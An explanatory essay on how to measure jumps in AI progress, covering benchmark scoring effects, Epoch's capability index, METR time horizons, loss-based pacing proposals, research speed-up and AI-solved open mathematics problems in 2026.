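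The way a benchmark awards marks can also create a jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of completing the task = p⁵⁰

| Success on each step | Average number of steps right | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 49 | 36% |
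| 99% | 49.5 | 60% |

Now suppose success on each step rose steadily from 80 to 90 per cent over ten years, then reached 99 per cent a year later. The size of the jump depends on which quantity one assumes was rising or falling at a constant rate:

| What stays the same each year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Percentage rise in full success | 7 years |
| Points added to success on each step | 8 years |
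| Percentage fall in errors on each step | 32 years |
| Points added to full success | 1,166 years |

This calculation was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities" in language models. Jason Wei and colleagues defined these in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some benchmarks, including arithmetic, models did little better than chance up to a certain size and then improved steeply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the steepness often came from the scoring. The answer to a sum is exactly right only if every digit is right, much as the 50-step task requires every step to be right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly.

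A model's arithmetic score can rise steeply without a sudden change in the model. But for anyone who needs correct sums, the model's usefulness does rise steeply, because nearly correct answers are useless to them.

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord applied similar arithmetic to longer tasks. He suggested that an AI agent may have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task's length increased by a fixed amount. Lewis draws on this idea to argue that small differences in success rate on single steps become large differences on long tasks.

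Even in 2026, a smooth measure doesn't make new abilities easy to forecast. OpenAI has for years privately tracked loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss had fallen to about 0.76. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky pointing out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

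### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that have taken different tests. Its formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(discrimination × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent. Its discrimination is how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch's software searches for the set of capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduces all the known scores.

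For a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, the formula gives:

| Capability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

A rise from 27 to 50 per cent therefore counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88 to 95. This equality is an assumption of the formula, which again uses the log-odds scale. Lewis objects that other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently, though probably only in the details. The bigger assumption is that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark.

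The zero of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is also arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and an earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7. Differences between scores may be meaningful, but ratios aren't, so a researcher computing years of progress in ECI should use a linear trend. A trend in the logarithm of the score would depend on where Epoch put the zero.

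The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0. The best score has recently been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so the interval spans almost six months of progress, and a model that seems two months ahead may not be ahead.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a metric with a more familiar unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and fits this formula:

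chance of success = σ(slope × (log of horizon − log of task length))

It has the same form as the formula for ECI, with the log of the horizon in place of capability and the log of the task length in place of difficulty. If a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours, the slope is 0.7 and the logarithms are in base 2. A three-hour task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so the logs differ by 2 and the chance of success is σ(0.7 × 2) = σ(1.4), or about 80 per cent.

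The best models improve in a fairly straight line on ECI, but their time horizons curve sharply upwards when plotted in hours. Much of the difference comes from the logarithmic relationship between scores and time horizons. Lewis found that a model's time horizon doubles with about every six percentage point increase in the share of METR's tasks it solves, so steady gains in the score look exponential in hours.

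Lewis thinks the same would be true of people, because the time someone needs for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder for them. For example, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers at tasks taken from METR's code, but they were probably not ten times as able. However, employers pay for labour by the hour, so hours may be a reasonable unit for a model's usefulness.

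Even doublings of the time horizon don't always represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

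The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the check could not test.

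*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also tried tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

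Work inside companies may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the projection for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The projection converts ECI scores into hours instead of using METR's tests directly, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone.

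The metric may become unreliable as horizons lengthen. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that few tasks are inherently a year long the way fixing a simple bug is inherently an hour long. Most big software projects are more like many tasks of a few weeks each. If so, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size, and its measured horizon could rise suddenly without much change in the model.

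### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 less than two and a half months later. METR estimated their time horizons at 293 and 719 minutes. On a linear scale, the gain of 426 minutes is greater than all earlier progress combined, which totaled 293 minutes. On a log scale, the gain is about 1.3 doublings (log₂(719/293)).

Lewis considers the linear reading absurd because it makes one new version more important than the whole previous history of AI. The result is also strange when measured in years of progress. If horizons had risen in a straight line from almost nothing in early 2019, they would have gained about 43 minutes a year. Opus 4.6 would then have been a jump of 9.7 years, nearly enough to count as moderate by AI Impacts' definition.

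On an exponential trend, the calculation is:

months ahead = doublings × doubling time − months elapsed

The answer depends on the doubling time, which was about seven months over the long run and nearer four months more recently. It depends even more on where the true horizon lies within METR's 95 per cent confidence interval:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings since Opus 4.5 | If the trend doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
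|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of interval) | 0.1 | 2 months behind | 2 months behind |
| 12 hours (best estimate) | 1.3 | 7 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 66 hours (top of interval) | 3.8 | 24 months ahead | 13 months ahead |

These figures treat the horizon of Opus 4.5 as exact, so the real uncertainty is even larger. Opus 4.6 may well have been ahead of the trend, but it was not a robust jump. Cotra explains that METR's tests were running out of difficult tasks. Only 19 tasks would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time.

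Better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes in the data reduces its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The change makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

Later results don't settle how far ahead the model was. If 12 hours was right in February and horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 75 hours by late November, but METR reported 27. The 12-hour estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for models than old ones of the same length. Comparing horizons from different sets of tasks therefore seems risky.

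### Months instead of years

AI Impacts' minimum for a jump, ten years of progress at the previous rate, suits AI badly. The largest jump it found in chess ratings was four years. It also found no ten-year jump from AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and helped to start the deep learning boom. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4 per cent. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, AlexNet's 9.4-point gain would have taken almost four years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of a linear trend, or about four years ahead of an exponential one.

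There were only two earlier records, so neither figure is reliable. But few people in the field would call AlexNet ordinary progress, so a cut-off that classes it as routine isn't much use for AI.

The cut-off is even less suitable now. At 16.6 points a year, a ten-year jump in ECI would require a model to gain more than 166 points at once. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, only 35 points above GPT-3.5, from March 2022. For time horizons, ten years at the current rate is 33 doublings, or about a ten-billion-fold increase. A researcher therefore learns almost nothing about a new model by finding that it was not a ten-year jump.

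Months are a more useful unit. A sensible cut-off depends on how far new models usually stray from the trend and how much warning somebody needs. A regulator who takes six months to respond to a new capability should care about a model that arrives six months early, though ECI isn't precise enough to be sure that a model was that early.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

When single jumps are hard to detect, researchers can look for a break in slope instead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

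For each metric, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and measured how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. They repeated this process, adding one observation each time. This guards against choosing a curve just because it is flexible enough to fit the known data. They also interpolated between releases so that a company couldn't appear to speed up just by releasing models more often.

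Progress had accelerated on three of the four metrics. For those three, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact rate is uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that ECI rose 90 per cent faster from April 2024 and METR's horizon rose 40 per cent faster from October 2024.

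WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have been hard to see. The other three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where training is easier because computers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

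Lewis offers a different explanation, that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, and they concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. As an invented example, suppose models always gain 5 points a year in language and 15 in mathematics. An index that is 80 per cent language and 20 per cent mathematics rises by 7 points a year. If its makers reverse the weights, it rises by 13 points a year, which looks like an acceleration of 86 per cent even though neither ability is improving any faster.

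METR's horizon might have a similar flaw. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. The apparent acceleration came at roughly the time models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look faster once models reached them. The two metrics would then agree because they share a distortion, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

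Epoch's results partly answer Lewis's objection, because the mathematics index also accelerated, and a shift from language to mathematics can't explain that. Lewis responds that only one of the index's component tests dates from before 2024, and that this test separates models less sharply than the later ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose makeup did not shift, showed no acceleration, but this doesn't favor either explanation, since both Lewis's and Epoch's predict it.

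Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. Benchmarks released since 2024 have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. This fits a change in what the index measures, but it could also have happened without one. A single change in 2024 also can't easily explain why METR still measured very fast growth in late 2026, long after models had moved to the longer tasks. Both explanations are probably partly right, and refitting the index on a fixed set of tests that covers the whole period would help separate them.

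Lewis makes the broader claim that no scale measures capability itself. Even a perfect scale for answering maths questions would measure something different from being good at maths. We can usually use scores to tell which of two models is better, and sometimes which of two gaps is bigger, but not whether one advance was exactly twice as large as another. If Lewis is right, researchers can say how far ahead of trend a model is on a named test, but not how far ahead its capability is. The test result is still enough for many practical decisions.

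### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic computes its own version of ECI from public and internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months, so Mythos Preview arrived about four months ahead of trend.

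Anthropic also estimated how much the slope had changed. The answer depended on where it placed the break:

| Start of the new trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 times |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 times |

The second estimate rests on a gain over just two months. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, so at first Mythos looked more like one unusually good model than the start of faster progress. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research and said it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

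METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. These figures come from Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR's chart can be read in different ways. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter redrew the chart using only public models, only Opus models, and only the largest model at each date. The commenter found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the data quite well.

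### Prediction error

Most language models first learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. The standard measure of how badly a model predicts is its loss:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 on internal code that OpenAI kept out of training. With natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

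In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's language models and proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Perplexity suits this purpose in some ways, because text prediction has no obvious ceiling, unlike a fixed exam, and small improvements remain visible.

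Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards the model for good results. A laboratory can also change its loss by adjusting how it trains or tests a model. And a limit on loss would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

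Kaplan's figures, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), illustrate the first drawback. The index is Anthropic's version of ECI:

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o1, an early reasoning model, loss did not change, but the index rose by 15.5 points, about a year of progress at Anthropic's pre-Mythos rate. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but a lower index than either reasoning model.

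Perplexity would therefore have hidden the arrival of reasoning models, and it could also exaggerate later progress. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then began improving again with GPT-5.3. When the earlier trend is that flat, a modest gain can count as a large jump, as with the Washington Monument.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because each laboratory measures loss on its own code. Kaplan says outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Models also divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average loss per token. Ord warns that newer models on OpenAI's curve may predict code better simply because their training data includes more of it.

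Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress is not reflected in perplexity. He predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their release dates and the perplexity of the pretrained models they were built on. At a fixed perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the result also holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could cut the rate of progress by about half at most. Using ordinary text instead of code made little difference, which partly answers Ord's concern.

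A cap might slow progress less than that, because laboratories would have a reason to get around it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns some correct tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems safer than relying on loss, but it also gives laboratories more freedom to emphasise whichever measure suits them, unless they agree in advance how to combine the measures.

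### Cost per task

A buyer may care less about what a model can do once than about what a finished piece of work costs. If someone keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the average cost is:

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Here is an invented comparison:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $2 | $4 |
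| Success rate | 10% | 80% |
| Cost per completed task, if checking is free | $20 | $5 |
| Cost per completed task, if each check costs $50 | $520 | $67.50 |

The newer model costs twice as much per attempt but less per completed task. Price per token doesn't include the cost of checking outputs or of failed attempts. If costs had been halving every year, the newer model's advantage would equal two years of progress if checking is free and about three if it isn't. Checking a program against its tests costs almost nothing, but checking legal advice is expensive.

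If no earlier model ever succeeded, the comparison can include an older method, just as the telegraph can be compared with ships. If a human expert charges $200 for the task and the older model was never worth using, the lowest cost of getting the task done falls from $200 to $67.50. That is about 1.6 years of progress if costs had been halving every year.

Lewis thinks economic measures are probably the least bad summary of AI progress, because what people pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them. But spending also depends on habits, competition and how quickly companies adopt new tools, so it may change long after capability does.

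### The speed-up of AI research

For someone worried about AI improving itself, the most direct metric is how much AI speeds up AI research. A simple formula shows why this is usually less than the speed-up on any one activity:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it four times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.6 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, research would still be only twice as fast as it was originally.

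Counting code can therefore mislead. Discussing Anthropic's reported rise in code output, METR researcher Kwa and several commenters considered a case where research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each originally took half the time. Code output could then at most double. A larger increase must mean that the other work has sped up or that much of the extra code is worth less. One commenter described the second situation, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

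Asking staff is easier but unreliable. In an Anthropic survey about Mythos Preview, 130 technical staff reported an average speed-up of about four times over working without AI. Anthropic thought the effect on overall progress was less than twofold, because research also needs computing power for experiments. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Earlier METR research also found that people struggle to judge their own speed-up.

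Direct experiments can disagree with both surveys and benchmarks. Lewis notes that in 2025 and early 2026, as time horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers gave results ranging from 20 per cent slower with AI to 20 per cent faster.

ECI may also relate unevenly to other metrics. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that a moderate recent rise in ECI accompanied a big increase in the research labour AI can supply. If so, ECI could stay on trend while research speeds up abruptly, perhaps because models have become reliable enough to work without constant supervision.

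Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. METR published its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regularly publishing how much of its AI research AI performs. This would be useful, but it wouldn't measure how much AI speeds up research. AI could do 90 per cent of the work and make research only slightly faster if it ran many experiments that researchers would once have skipped as unpromising.

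## AI achievements that have no earlier trend

Researchers can compare a new model's time horizon or ECI score with those of earlier models, but a proof of a famous open problem has no earlier trend to compare it with, because a theorem goes from unproved to proved in one step. AI systems settled hundreds of open problems in the second half of 2026, including some of the best known in mathematics.

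### Two famous problems

One of these achievements concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. It starts with a list of conditions about n statements that can each be true or false. Each condition gives three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one of them must hold. The puzzle is to find out whether any combination of values satisfies the whole list. Checking every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra statement doubles the work.

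In 1999, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest lists, for some fixed c above zero. A cleverer method might make the work double with every ten extra statements instead of every one, but the work would still keep doubling as the list grew.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (Computational Complexity, 2026), gives the new running time as 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n), leaving out constants and minor factors. This exponent eventually grows more slowly than n multiplied by any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later.

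In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which amounts to a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof found with Claude on 20 November 2026. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

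### How many problems, and how famous

The simplest metric is the number of open problems AI solves each month. According to Williams, a language model first resolved a somewhat famous problem in May 2026. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow counted 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, while Williams counts 706 significant results.

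Part of October's apparent leap on each of these counts comes from the timing of the release. The manuscript on one well-known conjecture is dated 23 September, so OpenAI had been saving up results. The count also depends on how many problems a laboratory tries, and a laboratory could double it by attempting twice as many with the same model. Fortnow notes that the AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received. If that figure and the 372 solved problems refer to the same set, the AI attempted more than 3,700.

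Nobody has a matching monthly count for human mathematicians, so the jump can't be measured in years of earlier progress. Fortnow's impression was that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Taken literally, that would be a jump of at least 30 years, which is moderate by AI Impacts' definition.

Counting only prominent problems avoids treating a minor conjecture as equal to the Riemann hypothesis. The Millennium Prize Problems make a good list because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose all seven in 2000, long before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. Grigori Perelman solved the first in about 2003. The next two complete solutions, to Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, came within 73 days of each other.

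Converting this into years gives very different answers depending on the period used to calculate the rate. One solution in the first three years is a rate of one every three years, so two more solutions equal six years of progress. Since 23 years had passed, mathematics would be 17 years behind the trend. If the rate is instead one solution in the 26 years up to 2026, two more would put mathematics 52 years ahead. AI Impacts wouldn't calculate either number from a single earlier solution.

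A problem's age is easy to find but is a poor guide to its difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was 27, but those ages mostly reflect when someone first posed each problem.

### Expert time, human help and cost

How much expert time an AI proof saves depends on when people would have found a proof without AI, which nobody knows. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had already written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Those mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it is correct, AI may have produced a proof only slightly earlier than people would have without it.

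There is some information on human help and computing, but only for a few results:

| Result in 2026 | What people did | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| Progress toward the Riemann hypothesis, August | A non-mathematician told Claude to try, and then to try again | 31 million tokens of output |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Several mathematicians coordinated the agents, but did not act as subject experts | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours, costing at least $10 million |
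| Anthropic's refutation of ETH, October | Nothing, until the core algorithm existed | 14 million tokens of output |

The figures for August come from Anthropic and those for September from Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November doesn't fit the apparent trend in these figures towards AI needing less help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. AI may simply need more help with harder problems.

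The same difficulty affects cost. At a hypothetical price of $50 per million tokens, the core algorithm for 3-SAT would have cost $700, less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of the Navier–Stokes result a month earlier. The problems were different, so this doesn't show that the price of a proof fell ten-thousandfold. The $700 may also leave out the cost of failed attempts.

The August result at least belongs to a series of measurable improvements. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain points, called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had gradually raised the share of zeros that they could prove lie there, and Claude raised it further. A researcher could measure the jump in that share in the usual way, but it's a strange metric for the hypothesis itself. The share is a limit, so it could reach 100 per cent even if some zeros were off the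 line, and a single such zero would make the hypothesis false.

### A faster method that nobody can use

The speeds of earlier 3-SAT methods are also known. *Applying Practice to Theory* (2008) describes a method from 2004 that takes about 1.33ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.41n). The natural metric is the coefficient of n in the exponent of 2. It is 1 for checking every combination, 0.41 for the 2004 method, and effectively zero for the new method.

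Suppose the record was 1 in 1971, when the computer scientist Stephen Cook published the paper that made such problems famous. It then fell by about 0.018 a year until 2004. At that rate, it would take 23 years to fall from 0.41 to zero. It took 22, so the jump is only one year. A slight improvement in 2011, to 1.31ⁿ, would have made the jump just over ten years. If the trend is exponential instead, the record never reaches zero, so the jump is infinite.

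The jump is zero for anyone with a real list of conditions to satisfy. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just checks every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (statements and conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. With 100 statements, checking every combination means about 10³⁰ possibilities, compared with about 2 trillion (1.33¹⁰⁰) for the algorithm from 2004, so the new algorithm is much worse in practice.

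Practical programs mostly use conflict-driven clause learning, which records why a partial solution failed to avoid repeating the mistake. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this technique. That seems likely, but Szeider's threshold applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

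The change in theory is still large, because computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, it implied that checking every possible group is close to the best way to find k people in a network who all know each other. Such conclusions may still be true, but they have lost their main support. The new algorithm does not lead to new results on other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

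### Did FrontierMath give any warning?

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5 per cent when that tier launched in July 2025. The news site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a revised version by September 2026. Someone watching this score would have known that AI was improving very quickly at mathematics, but it's less clear that they could have predicted the proofs.

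In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many of the more optimistic experts cited progress on FrontierMath, but several forecasters pointed out that models were solving less than 10 per cent of its Tier 4 problems. Those who looked at the speed of progress on the benchmark did better than those who looked at the level of performance.

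As with perplexity, even a perfect forecast of the Tier 4 score wouldn't have predicted when AI would prove a particular theorem, because nobody knew what score corresponded to that ability. OpenAI's AI resolved its first somewhat famous problem in May, months before Tier 4 was nearly complete. In October, with Tier 4 almost entirely solved, OpenAI's AI still failed on more than 90 per cent of the open problems it was given. Problems with known answers are evidently much easier than problems nobody has solved. Now that the best score is near 100 per cent, Tier 4 scores can't be used to predict the next proof.

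### Measuring surprise

An event with no earlier trend may still have earlier forecasts, and a researcher can measure how far it departed from those. If the forecasters gave a probability:

surprise = log₂(1 / probability they gave to what happened)

The unit of surprise is the bit. An event with a probability of 50 per cent, such as a coin landing heads, carries one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another.

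Before the Riemann proof, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Williams. The surprise was therefore log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, slightly more than the surprise of tossing three heads in a row. If they had said 1 per cent, the surprise would have been 6.6 bits.

If forecasters gave a date, the researcher can subtract the actual date from it. By Tao's guess of 2050, the Riemann proof came 24 years early. LEAP's experts gave a 20 per cent chance of AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and 60 per cent by 2040. A straight line between those points crosses 50 per cent in the middle of 2037, so the Navier–Stokes result came about 11 years early. AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off is for years of progress, so it doesn't apply to these gaps between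 expected and actual dates.

Other forecasts make the Navier–Stokes proof look less surprising:

| Forecast | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts, 2025: AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| A prediction market, July 2025: AI solves one between 2025 and 2029 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| The forecasting site Metaculus, November 2025: AI solves the next one, whenever that is | 38% | 1.4 bits |

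The market is *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, and the Metaculus question is *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Their lower figures come partly from easier questions. If the market's 31 per cent was spread evenly over the months to the end of 2029, only about 8 per cent fell before the actual proof in September 2026, which would be 3.6 bits of surprise. The Metaculus question has no deadline, so it measures surprise only at who solved the problem, not at how soon.

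One unlikely event isn't enough to show that forecasters were wrong, because events with a 10 per cent chance should happen about one time in ten. A forecaster who always says 10 per cent, and is right to, will average about 0.47 bits of surprise per question, since the one event in ten that happens carries 3.3 bits and the nine that don't carry only 0.15 bits each. If the events actually happen half the time, the average is 1.7 bits. It therefore takes many forecasts to tell bad luck from a consistent mistake. The forecasts should also be about different things. Navier–Stokes and Riemann are not really separate tests, because the same improvement in AI lies behind both.

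### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider range of predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

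Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025, Todd wrote that a continuation of the trend implied 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94 per cent by September. (The figure of 97.6 per cent is for Tier 4.)

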